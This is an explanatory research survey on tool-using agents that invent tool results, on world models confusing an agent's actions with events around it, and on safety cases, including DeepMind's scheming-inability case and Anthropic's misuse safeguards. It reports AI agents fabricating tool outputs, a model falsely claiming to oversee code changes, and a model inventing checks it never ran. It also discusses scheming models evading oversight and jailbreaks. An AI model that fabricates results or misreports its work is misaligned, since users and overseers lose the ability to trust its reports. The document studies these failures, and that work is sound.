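*R1-Searcher* (2025) masks retrieved documents because the model is not supposed to generate them. *MaskSearch* (2025) masks them both when the model imitates example searches and when it learns from rewards. *R-Search* (2025) also masks retrieved documents, but not the model's summaries of the evidence in them. The summaries depend on what the search engine returned, but the model writes them, so it makes sense to train on them.

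Masking affects what the model learns from these attempts, but the model can still write something that looks like a search result, which it may already have learned to do from other text. So the program that runs the model also has to stop it after each request and insert the real result.

### Invented tool results

When the program doesn't do this, an agent can report results from tools that never ran. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 agents on tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In 0 to 42.5 percent of attempts, depending on the model, the agent reported a tool's result although no tool had run. These figures are minimums, because the detection method missed some cases.

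The program around the models was partly the cause. It let a model write a tool request and a final answer in a single response, and if it found a final answer, it ended the task without running the tool. The answer then contained whatever result the model predicted. This happened in 462 of the commercial models' 469 attempts without a tool call. One model called tools in 61 percent of attempts with this program but in 93.5 percent with a standard tool-calling interface, so the figures reflect the program as well as the models.

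Ordinary scoring can hide the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4 percent when Gurram checked whether its answers shared words with a description of the task, but 5.6 percent when he checked the tool calls and reported values. In another test, he secretly changed one detail of the first tool call, for example requesting the weather in Manchester instead of London. This raised the error rate across seven models from 52.4 to 74.5 percent, because the agents seldom noticed that the result was for the wrong request. Gemini 2.0 Flash was almost unaffected, but only because it rarely ran tools.

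Most of these models are old by late-2026 standards, but newer ones make similar mistakes. *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, a commentary on Anthropic's May 2026 report about that model, lists several failures from the report. In one, the model falsely claimed to be watching over proposed code changes. In another, it made up a check that it had not carried out. Users of Anthropic's coding agent have also reported that when the program cancels several tool calls at once, the model sometimes writes the output it expected. In one reported case, it also invented an instruction from the user. These individual cases don't show how often such failures happen.

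An agent can also invent what it sends to a tool. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a user asking a factory agent about defects at the bonding station. The agent searched for BOND-1, an identifier it had made up. No station had that identifier, so the search found nothing, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a controlled test with 72 tool calls, the model invented 43 percent of the identifiers. The mistake resembles the one with the two boxes, because the agent treated its own guess as information from someone who knew the factory.

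*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with a related error, in which an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist or adds a setting the tool doesn't have. The agent is wrong about its options rather than the result. This error is easier to catch, because a program can check each call against the list of available tools before running it.

A program can't as easily check whether a real tool has returned a usable answer. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which an agent calls the right tool but gets nothing it can use. They gave a 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, questions that it could answer only with a tool, and made the tool fail in eight ways. Their main analysis covers 688 questions. In 14.1 percent of cases, the model either presented a value that the tool's response did not support or gave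 a false reason for not answering. The unsupported values included invented numbers, as well as corrupted or blacked-out text that the model passed on as the answer.

The rate of dishonest answers depended mainly on how the tool reported the failure. When the response was marked as an error, the model never answered dishonestly under the main instructions. When the response was marked as successful but the value was blacked out, the model answered dishonestly 45.3 percent of the time. Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard instructions in nine widely used agent frameworks, and none of them specified what the model should do if a tool failed.

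Adding one sentence to the instructions reduced the rate from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. The sentence required the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering. An agent can decide to call a tool but can't control whether the tool works, and the added sentence makes it check whether it did.

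## Can world models separate what the agent does from what happens around it?

World models can partly separate an agent's actions from other events, but seldom by learning from ordinary recordings alone. Those recordings show people's decisions and everything else together. A kitchen video doesn't mark which movements someone chose, and a driving log in which two cars miss each other doesn't show what would have happened if neither driver had braked. The models that best separate actions from other events have had extra help, such as action labels, limits on which inputs a prediction may use, or recordings of failures.

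### Inferring actions from video

Recordings labelled with a robot's actions are expensive, because a person usually has to operate the robot. Unlabelled video is plentiful, so researchers build latent action models, which try to work out from video alone what the agent did. The first part of such a model compares two consecutive frames, *o* and *o′*, and compresses the change into a short list of numbers, *z*, called the latent action. The second part receives the earlier frame and *z* and tries to reproduce the later frame. Training adjusts both parts to make the reproduction, *ô′*, as accurate as possible:

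z = f(o, o′), ô′ = g(o, z), minimise the average of ‖ô′ − o′‖²

Designers hope *z* will hold what the agent did, since it is too short to hold the whole later frame. They can then use latent actions as the controls of a world model or as training labels for a robot's policy, with a small labelled dataset to translate them into real movements.

But this objective does not refer to an agent. If wind moves the leaves behind a robot arm, the second part needs information about both the leaves and the arm to reproduce the later frame. A passer-by or a shaking camera has the same effect. Researchers call changes that the agent's actions do not cause "exogenous noise". A world model that encodes them as actions overstates the agent's control, because a planner using it could treat the passer-by stepping aside as something the agent can choose.

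### Why the larger movement wins

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a simplified version in which both parts are linear. Each new frame is the old one plus a change *q* that the agent causes and a change ε that it does not:

o′ = o + q + ε

If neither change depends on the current frame, training amounts to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. The latent action therefore captures the largest sources of variation, whether or not the agent caused them.

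Suppose *z* is a single number, the arm's movement has a variance of 1, the leaves' movement has a variance of 4, and the two are independent and affect different pixels. If *z* encodes the arm's movement, the remaining error is 4. If it encodes the leaves' movement, the remaining error is 1, so training leads *z* to encode the leaves. If the leaves' variance were 0.25, *z* would encode the arm instead. Adding a second number to *z* doesn't remove the strongly moving leaves from it, because *z* then encodes both movements.

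Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with eight-dimensional actions. When other agents' effects had a quarter of the variance of the agent's own, the model encoded the agent's actions first, and a latent action *z* of eight numbers worked best. When other agents' effects had four times the variance, the model encoded those effects first, and no length of *z* excluded them. Moderate noise spread evenly over the whole observation, like sensor noise, did little harm.

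Skilled behaviour causes a different problem. If the recorded agent always does the same thing in the same situation, the second part of the model can predict the resulting change from the earlier frame, and *z* does not need to represent it. The model then treats the agent's habit as part of how the environment changes, which understates the agent's control. In the simulations, the more predictable the agent was, the less information *z* contained about its actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend adding exploratory behaviour to recordings of experts.

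They also trained the model to predict the true action wherever a label was available. Labels for only 1 percent of the data were enough for it to learn the agent's actions despite the stronger noise, although this result comes from the linear simulation.

### Leakage from the next frame

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* how the noise gets into the latent action, *z*. The second part of the model has to reproduce the later background as well as the agent, and *z* is its only source of information about how the background has changed. They prove that in the linear model, if the background varies enough, the latent action in every best-fitting solution depends on the later background. Longer training can't remove this dependence because the objective rewards it.

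One demonstration used videos of a real robot, paired with edited versions in which a different robot makes the same movement. A latent action was computed from an earlier frame showing the original robot and a later frame showing the replacement. An existing model, LAPA, then received this latent action and the earlier frame. If the latent action had contained only the movement, LAPA would have shown the original robot in its new position. Instead, its output resembled the replacement robot, so the latent action had carried that robot's appearance.

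Lee and colleagues tested three remedies on the robot videos. The first also uses *z* to predict something the background should not affect, such as the true action. The second takes *z* from one version of a scene and uses it to predict the next frame of another version in which the agent makes the same movement, so only information common to both versions helps. The third replaces raw pixels with the output of DINOv2, an image model that often responds more to objects than to their surroundings.

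| Training method | Error in recovering the robot's movement (0 is perfect) | Extra similarity to the wrong robot's frame (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.419 | +0.69 |
| With a second prediction target | 0.120 | −3.95 |
| With prediction across versions | 0.359 | −3.18 |
| With DINOv2 | 0.315 | −3.36 |

A positive number in the last column means that the output looked more like the replacement robot than the original. All three remedies reversed this, but only the second prediction target greatly improved the recovery of movements. In another test, Lee and colleagues trained policies on latent actions for a simulated running cheetah, with shifting colours and camera angles as noise. The standard method had a normalised score of 0.05, and the remedies raised it to between 0.15 and 0.18, a large relative gain from a very low base.

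Each remedy relies on outside knowledge of what counts as background, which can be wrong. For example, if the two versions of a scene come from two cameras filming the same passer-by, the passer-by's movement appears in both and can still end up in *z*. Lee and colleagues also suggest optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves, as a second prediction target. Optical flow ignores many changes in appearance, but it would still register the passer-by's movement.

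### Predicting other drivers from a plan

In driving, the ego vehicle's path is usually known, and the difficulty is predicting how other drivers will respond to it. A predictor that ignores the ego vehicle's plan understates the vehicle's influence on other drivers, so the vehicle drives too cautiously. Many predictors therefore take the planned path as an input. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that this can make a predictor overstate that influence, because it treats the plan as an observation rather than an intervention.

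The drivers in the recordings were reacting to one another. Suppose that at one junction, the other car slows down half the time, for reasons unrelated to the driver waiting to pull out. Waiting drivers pull out 90 percent of the time if the other car is slowing and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. In the recordings where someone pulled out, the other car was slowing in 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90 percent of cases. A predictor trained on these recordings will therefore give a 90 percent chance that the other car slows if the ego vehicle pulls out. But if the ego vehicle pulls out regardless of what the other car is doing, that car will be slowing only half the time.

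Tang and colleagues simulated two cars heading for the same crossing point, each 15 metres away. The human was driving at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the robot would normally give way. Instead, the robot planned to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second. When the model was given this plan as an observation, it predicted that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the researchers ran the plan 10,000 times, the human sometimes did not yield, and often braked much later than predicted when they did. The prediction was in effect for a human who knew the robot's plan in advance, but a real driver can react only to what the robot has done so far.

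This suggests a test that needs only recorded data. If the plan is an intervention, the ego vehicle's position four seconds from now can't affect what another driver does in the next two. Tang and colleagues ran this test on Trajectron++, a leading predictor at the time, using nuScenes, a public set of city driving recordings. They split each six-second ego path into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved predictions of what other road users did in the first two seconds. They used Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one input over all combinations of the others.

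The first part of the path contributed 0.0148 to accuracy, and the second and third contributed 0.0049 and 0.0044. The later two contributions should have been zero, but came from a component that read the whole plan before making any prediction. When Tang and colleagues blocked that component and left one that supplied the plan step by step, the later contributions fell to almost exactly zero.

Ordinary accuracy scores can favour the faulty version. On one measure, based on the probability the model assigned to the path another road user took, including the plan as an input improved the original model's score by 13.4 percent and the corrected one's by only 4.8 percent. The original's advantage is real when it predicts recorded traffic, because the recorded drivers' later movements contain clues about what others did earlier. A planner can't use those clues, because its plan is not a reaction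 to events that haven't happened yet. Tang and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks apply their test before comparing accuracy.

Passing the test by Tang and colleagues is necessary but not sufficient. As Zhang, Cui and colleagues explain in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), the recorded action must also give the model no information about the world beyond what is in the history. The two-box puzzle involves a similar problem. Suppose a driver pulls out because someone waved, but the camera missed the wave. The first moments of the driver's path then contain evidence of the wave, and the test doesn't check for it there.

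### Crashes that the models left out

Driving world models also learn from a selective record. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (November 2026) tested whether such models can predict an imminent crash, using 100 dashcam scenes in which the ego vehicle crashed. Each model received one camera frame and the path the ego vehicle took, but no information about how other road users would move. It then generated a short video of what would follow. People who did not know which model had made each video judged whether it showed a collision.

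When started half a second before the crash, an existing model called Vista generated a collision in 9 percent of scenes, and another, GEM, did so in 12 percent. The researchers' own model, trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, did so in 86 percent. Vista and GEM also had low rates when started 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds before the crash. The uncertainty of long forecasts can't explain the failures at half a second, when the danger is usually visible.

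The videos without a collision avoided it in four ways:

- The ego vehicle left the path it had been given, for example by slowing or stopping. This was the most common way for both models.
- The gap stopped closing, because the other vehicle moved in step with the ego vehicle or the scene froze.
- Another road user changed speed or direction.
- Another road user vanished.

The first two accounted for nearly two thirds of all scenes for both models. In one scene, a van crosses the ego vehicle's path and the two collide. Vista made the van disappear, and GEM stopped the ego vehicle. In another, the ego vehicle runs into the car ahead. Vista kept the gap constant, and GEM made the car ahead speed away.

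The cause is selective data. In the training recordings, drivers nearly always braked or steered out of dangerous situations, and the models learned these safe endings as if they were how the world behaves. Routine datasets contain almost no crashes, because crashes are rare and nobody can safely stage many of them on public roads.

A model trained on crashes might predict them even in safe situations, so the study also used clips in which nothing went wrong. It then tested whether better predictions lead to better choices, using a common scoring rule that rewards safety, progress and comfort.

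| Test | Vista | GEM | Model trained on accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crashes predicted, half a second before | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collisions, safe clips from the accident dataset | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| False collisions, routine driving | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Average score when choosing between two paths | 0.637 | not tested | 0.783 |
| Correct choice before a dummy crosses | 100% | not tested | 90% |
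| Correct choice while a dummy crosses | 30% | not tested | 100% |

The test of choosing between two paths used 200 difficult scenes in which two driving policies proposed different paths and only one was good. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959. The worse paths all scored below 0.2, so choosing at random would have scored between 0.48 and 0.58. Vista's predictions were therefore only slightly better than guessing, while the new model's closed much of the gap between guessing and always choosing correctly.

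The last two rows are based on six trials in which a person drove a research van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart. The researchers later used each model to choose between driving on and braking at 60 moments from the recordings. Once the dummy was crossing, Vista's predictions led to driving on 70 percent of the time, often because the generated video kept the dummy at a constant distance. The new model led to three mistakes, all of them braking slightly too early.

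These results are strong evidence that the existing models miss crashes, but weaker evidence about how much the accident videos alone contribute, because the new model's training objective also gave extra weight to other road users. The crash scenes came from the same dataset as its accident videos, though not from the clips it had trained on, and the dummy trials were few and run at low speed.

The false-alarm rate in routine driving also needs a larger test, because 100 routine clips are too few to tell whether the rate is 1 percent or far lower. If one moment in 10,000 precedes a crash, a model with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms for each real crash. The model is too slow to use in a moving car, since it takes about 23 seconds to generate one short video.

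### How far this is the same error

Vista predicts a safe outcome for nearly every path, including dangerous ones, even though it isn't conditioned on a good outcome. A planner that relies on it is therefore about as optimistic as the return-conditioned policy that crashed whenever the car in front braked.

In the earlier notation, the model's estimate of P(e | a) hardly changes with *a*. Driving on looks about as safe as braking, so the planner treats safety as fixed even though its own choice would decide it. The model therefore understates the planner's control, although the resulting driving looks overconfident. The recorded drivers were safe partly because they braked, but the model treats their braking as part of the environment.

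The mix-up is clearest when the generated ego vehicle leaves its given path. The planner needs a forecast of what happens if it drives on but gets one of what happens if it slows down, because the model has replaced the planner's decision with what earlier drivers usually did. When another car swerves out of the way, the model has made a similar mistake about that driver's decision. A van that vanishes is just a bad forecast, since no driver could make a van vanish.

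Unlike the faulty rules in the first section, which no evidence about probabilities could correct, a driving world model takes the ego vehicle's path as an input, so the right data can teach it what depends on that path. More of the same data would not help much, because another thousand hours of careful driving would mostly add more examples that end safely.

The planner's search can then make things worse. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFER* that a planner that picks the action with the highest predicted value tends to choose actions that its world model overrates. Suppose three manoeuvres are each worth 50, but the model predicts 40, 50 and 60. The planner picks the third and expects 10 points more than it will get. The more unusual manoeuvres it considers, the more likely it is to find one that the model badly misjudges. This does overstate control, because the planner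 in effect treats the model's mistakes as real opportunities.

### Supplying the missing failures

The obvious remedy is to train on failures, but this requires a source of failures. *SAFER* generates them in simulation through deliberately poor driving, either by letting half-trained policies drive or by using a script to disturb the vehicle's controls. The simulation continues until the consequences appear. An expert policy labels every situation with the action it would have taken and how good the situation is, so the world model learns where mistakes lead and the planner learns how to recover from them.

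Qu and colleagues train the part of their system that predicts collision risk so that braking harder never raises the predicted risk. This builds in some knowledge of what the driver controls, although the assumption would be wrong if another car were following too closely. The system then keeps updating its world model from its own driving. In the CARLA driving simulator, it completed 95 percent of the route on average, the best result among the methods compared. It had a simplified overhead view of the traffic, which a real car would have to construct from its sensors.

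*RISE* (2026) generates the missing failures as video. A general-purpose video generator takes a frame from a real driving log and a description of an incident, and produces a ten-second clip. Another program then estimates the ego vehicle's path from the clip. Such clips can show a model what a crash looks like, but they don't show how often a given manoeuvre would lead to that incident, because the prompt specifies it. The video generator may also depict traffic behaviour incorrectly.

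### Simulated traffic that reacts

To test a driving policy, developers need simulated traffic that responds to it. Many simulators replay a log, so every other vehicle follows its recorded path whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle brakes where the recorded driver did not, the car behind may drive into it. Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this the "ghost effect" in *CausalDrive*. In this case, replay makes the policy look worse than it is because it understates the ego vehicle's influence on other traffic. Replay can also hide real danger, for example if the policy's manoeuvre would have made another driver swerve.

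Replay is right for some questions, though. An accident investigator may ask what would have happened in a particular incident if the driver had braked a second earlier. If a car came out of a side street in the log, it should usually still come out in the altered version, since its driver would have had no time to react to the change. Zhang, Cui and colleagues show that world models often lose such events because they receive only the new path and the frames from before the change, and from these they generate a plausible future in which the car may never appear.

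The rest of the log contains the missing information. Zhang, Cui and colleagues transfer what the camera later recorded into the new viewpoint and use the world model to fill in only what the camera had not recorded. In tests with two world models, this recovered much more of the lost events. They limit the method to about a second after the change, roughly how long drivers take to perceive something and respond. After that, other people's behaviour starts to depend on the new action, and the simulator has to predict that behaviour.

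*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, November 2026) is a model that makes such predictions. It generates two videos together from a single camera image, one from the driver's viewpoint and one showing the road from above as simple shapes. The overhead video makes it easier to keep track of where each vehicle is. In the paper's examples, a following car slows down after the ego vehicle cuts in, and a crossing car stops when the ego vehicle proceeds. If a manoeuvre leaves no time to react, the video can end in a collision. Changing only the random seed can also change how the same manoeuvre ends, so the ego vehicle's choice influences the other drivers without determining what they do.

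Seo and colleagues had 25 people compare videos from *BirdDreams* with videos from a similar model that lacked the overhead view. Across 375 comparisons, participants judged the surrounding traffic more realistic in the *BirdDreams* video 57 percent of the time and in the other video 24 percent of the time, with the rest tied. They reported a missing reaction in the *BirdDreams* video in 11 percent of comparisons and in the other video in 19 percent.

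People watching a video can judge whether a reaction is plausible, but not whether drivers would yield in 60 or 95 percent of such cases, and a planner needs that rate. *BirdDreams* was trained on about 670 hours of recorded driving, so its simulated drivers may react in ways that end safely because the recorded drives did.

*CausalDrive* lets the user directly influence how other drivers react. It takes the first camera frame, the ego vehicle's path and a written description of how people drive, and generates about 12 frames per second. With the same frame and path, changing the description can switch other drivers from yielding politely to rushing through. The description shifts how likely drivers are to yield but does not script each vehicle.

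Developers can use this to test one driving policy against many kinds of traffic, much as analysts in robust decision making test one strategy against many futures. In that method's terms, the description is an exogenous uncertainty (X). If a planner could search over descriptions as well as paths, it would plan to drive fast through a busy junction and choose a description in which everyone else gives way, even though the car can't control what other drivers do.

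## Which claims in a safety case depend on people the developer does not control?

A claim about how a product behaves in a test depends mostly on its developer, but a claim that the product will not cause serious harm nearly always depends on other people too, such as customers who leave a safeguard on, staff who notice a problem, or contractors who screen their workers. A safety case can state both claims in the same confident present tense, which leads readers to overlook whose actions the second one depends on. An assumption about what pilots would do contributed to two air crashes. AI companies' published safety arguments rest on similar assumptions, and some of the most important became known only after publication.

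### Claims, evidence, context and assumptions

A safety case divides a main claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as a test result, can support each. Context and assumptions limit the argument. The context specifies where the claim applies, for example to which version of the system and which users. The assumptions are statements the argument relies on without supporting them.

The developer of the monitoring software might claim that it detects dangerous use by customers, with the evidence that it flagged 98 of 100 staged cases. The context could be business customers who receive the version that is on by default, and the assumption could be that they leave it on. The test supports the claim about the software, but not the assumption that customers leave it on.

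The developer could avoid the assumption by changing the context to "customers who have the monitoring on". This is legitimate if the conclusion is narrowed to match. If the developer still concludes that the product is safe to sell to everyone, the argument no longer accounts for the customers' decision about whether to use the monitoring.

### The rule for a machine and its surroundings

In the 1990s the computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave gave requirements engineering, the study of what a system has to achieve, a rule for finding such gaps:

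S, K ⊢ R

R is the requirement, or what people want to be true in the world. S is the specification, which describes what the machine does at the points where it interacts with the world. K is domain knowledge, the facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that S and K together logically imply R. S alone rarely implies R, because people usually want something to happen outside the parts of the world the machine directly interacts with.

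Jackson and Zave distinguish descriptions of how things are from descriptions of how someone would like them to be. K may contain only the first kind. For the monitoring software:

- R: someone is alerted to dangerous use by customers.
- S: whenever the software is running, it sends an alert about dangerous use.
- K: customers run the software.

The logic is valid, but if customers have to switch the software on themselves, K is written as a fact when it is only something the developer hopes is true. Checking the logic won't reveal this, because a valid argument can have a false premise. Someone has to find out whether customers switch the software on.

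Surveys also have to measure the share of misuse that monitoring covers, not just the share of customers who switch it on. In the earlier example, 60 percent of customers switched the monitoring on, and their misuse rate was 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for all customers. The software could therefore detect 0.6 × 4 / 6, or 40 percent, of misuse. A developer who assumed it could detect 60 percent would be wrong even if the survey measured adoption perfectly, because careless customers were less likely to switch the monitoring on.

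A safety case overstates the developer's control if its assumptions about the environment (K) include a hope about what other people will do, and understates that control if they include something the machine's own design changes. Building monitoring into the machine moves that premise from K to the machine's specification (S), where the developer can make it true.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made both errors in one assumption about pilots. The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly even when the angle was safe. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that the pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it, if necessary by following an existing procedure to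 switch off the motor that moved the horizontal tail.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. False sensor readings had triggered MCAS on both flights.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing assumed they would. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that caused the movement. On the real flights, the bad readings also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude while the pilots had to work out what was happening.

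A US House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had earlier evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing was partly hoping that the premise would hold, since it could not make pilots react in four seconds. It also treated their reaction as a fixed fact about pilots, although its choices about alerts, manuals and training affected how they reacted. Even the right reaction was not always enough. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor but were flying too fast to move the tail by hand.

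US regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. These changes moved much of the burden from K to S. The safety argument still depends on pilots responding, but they now have to practise in a simulator. The Safety Board recommended that manufacturers who rely on a quick response consider every alert that a failure could cause.

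### DeepMind's case and the people watching the model

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, was not capable of causing severe harm in this way. Their argument had two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as good at acting unnoticed as the most skilled humans, and would also need situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what setting it is in.
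2. In tests, the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning and doubts more explicitly than most developers, and for publishing the tests. But they found important gaps, several of which concern people rather than the model.

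The first part of DeepMind's argument is that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. A safety case about what a model can't do therefore depends on what the people around it will notice. Barrett and colleagues looked for the evidence behind this argument and found a short paragraph about how companies' oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them. They considered this an intuitive analogy rather than a supported claim.

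They offered two counter-examples in which ordinary controls failed even though nobody at the company was hiding anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate, cost the United Kingdom alone at least $2 billion. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

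CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. DeepMind's paper didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Elsewhere, DeepMind has described severe harm as an incident serious enough to harm humanity significantly, and even the CrowdStrike failure might not meet that standard.

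Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind's analogy concerns sabotage, so they don't show that a saboteur would have succeeded. Still, in each case a harmful change passed ordinary checks without anyone trying to hide it, and the analogy holds only if that can't happen. DeepMind could defend a narrower premise by describing the checks on its own systems and showing how often they catch harmful changes.

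The paper does not describe the deployment in enough detail to show which claims depend on people the developer does not control. It applies to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers could not tell which teams would use the model, for what work, who would check it, or whether "the model" included connected tools and other software. In Jackson and Zave's terms, most of K, the domain knowledge, is missing. The premise that overseers will catch a problem may be reasonable for a small research team whose members read everything the model writes, but not for a large organisation where it produces more than anyone can read.

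Before the review began, DeepMind answered one question about the main claim in its diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This is much broader than a claim about scheming. From Phuong's clarification, Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had made the claim this broad deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The argument therefore depends even more on the overseers. DeepMind was also able to comment on a draft of the review.

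DeepMind has more control over the second part of the argument, which is about the tests. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research.

### Abilities the developer is building

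The case also understates DeepMind's control. It assumes that certain abilities will stay absent for a while, including in the model's immediate successors within four months. But DeepMind decides what those successors are trained to do, and many of these abilities make a model more useful. A model that understands its situation can do more work without help. Planning, creativity and a sense of what other people believe help with ordinary tasks as well as stealth. Barrett and colleagues point out that the developer is working to create the abilities that would invalidate its safety case.

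DeepMind measured one model, and its next training run may change the result. The customer survey had a similar problem, because it measured customers under one default and applied the result to another. A developer influences which abilities emerge from training but does not control them exactly. It does choose whether to train a new model, how much to change, and when to test again.

An expiry date alone is therefore a poor limit on how long such a case remains valid. The reviewers want developers to state which observed behaviour would invalidate the case, and to reassess it after a model update, a jump in ability or a wider deployment. The developer controls model updates and wider deployment, so it can commit in advance to reassessing the case after either.

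### Sorting the premises of a misuse case

Safety cases about misuse have to deal with people who want the safeguards to fail. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that hires testers to attack its safeguards and measures how much effort they need. The developer then enters the result into a model of how far that effort would discourage real attackers, and updates the estimate after release as new threats appear. It chooses the safeguards and the testers, and it influences how much effort an attack takes, but it can only estimate how many people want to cause harm, how persistent they are and how closely the testers resemble them.

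The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar argument for real products. In its section on known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". Its more capable models have classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The company also tries to find jailbreaks, the methods people use to get round a model's safeguards. The main premises about other people can be sorted like this:

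| People involved | What Anthropic does | What it influences | What it can only monitor or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who want to cause harm | Runs classifiers | How hard it is to get sustained help | How many there are and how skilled they are |
| Customers exempt from the classifiers | Decides whom to exempt | How carefully customers limit access | What exempt users intend |
| Independent security researchers | Offers up to $45,000 for a new, widely applicable jailbreak | How many take part and report what they find | Whether others find one first |
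| Firms that watch criminal markets | Hires them | Where they look | What criminals share out of sight |
| People trying to steal a model | Secures it | How difficult theft is | What governments and skilled insiders can do |

Anthropic did not do this sorting, and some entries are debatable, but it shows how much of the rating depends on the two right-hand columns. For example, Anthropic sets the reward for jailbreaks, but researchers decide whether to take part. An average of more than 100 have been active each month since May 2025, which is good evidence that they participate but weaker evidence that they find what a determined attacker would.

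Anthropic decides whether to exempt users from the classifiers, but the claim that exempt users are trustworthy partly depends on checks by the customer or the government. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users. For a version of Claude on classified government networks, Anthropic relies on US government security clearances, which it notes millions of people hold, and is willing to serve any authorised user without the classifiers. A few hundred other users also had exemptions.

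Anthropic says its most important assumption about attackers is that non-experts would need a model's help over weeks or months, so it gives priority to jailbreaks that work reliably across many requests. It says it can't be confident that a single session would not help substantially. If the assumption is wrong, Anthropic would have less confidence in its safeguards, though the classifiers should still block short requests and many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse.

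This is better than DeepMind's treatment of oversight, because readers can see the premise and what would follow if it failed. The evidence for the premise is limited. In a trial with Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet, though every participant made critical errors. A two-day planning exercise can't show how much help people would need to carry out a project lasting months. Anthropic also acknowledges that it is uncertain about attackers' skills and how much practical knowledge they would lack.

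If a safety case depends on a claim that the developer can't control, the developer needs to monitor whether it still holds. In 2025 Anthropic described checking conversations afterwards as a way to find jailbreaks in actual use. By February 2026 it had given this lower priority because the results had rarely led to useful action. It continued to pay outside firms to search for jailbreaks that people were sharing or selling, but those searches won't find a jailbreak that someone keeps private.

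### The contractors missing from the February report

The February report had left out a large group of people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the classifiers had not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models.

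The February case therefore relied on the unstated premise that the vendors would keep dangerous people out. Anthropic now acknowledges that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It revised its February rating from very low to low.

One of the failures involved "Anthropic runs classifiers", which the table lists under what Anthropic does. The company's decision to run them was enough for most traffic, but a setting meant for internal use had switched them off for the contractors. A developer needs evidence about its own actions too, especially when thousands of people work on its systems.

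Anthropic later had a model search every message people sent through the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the testing, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. The result is reassuring about what happened, but it doesn't support the original premise about the vendors, and it depends on the model having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic also concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely.

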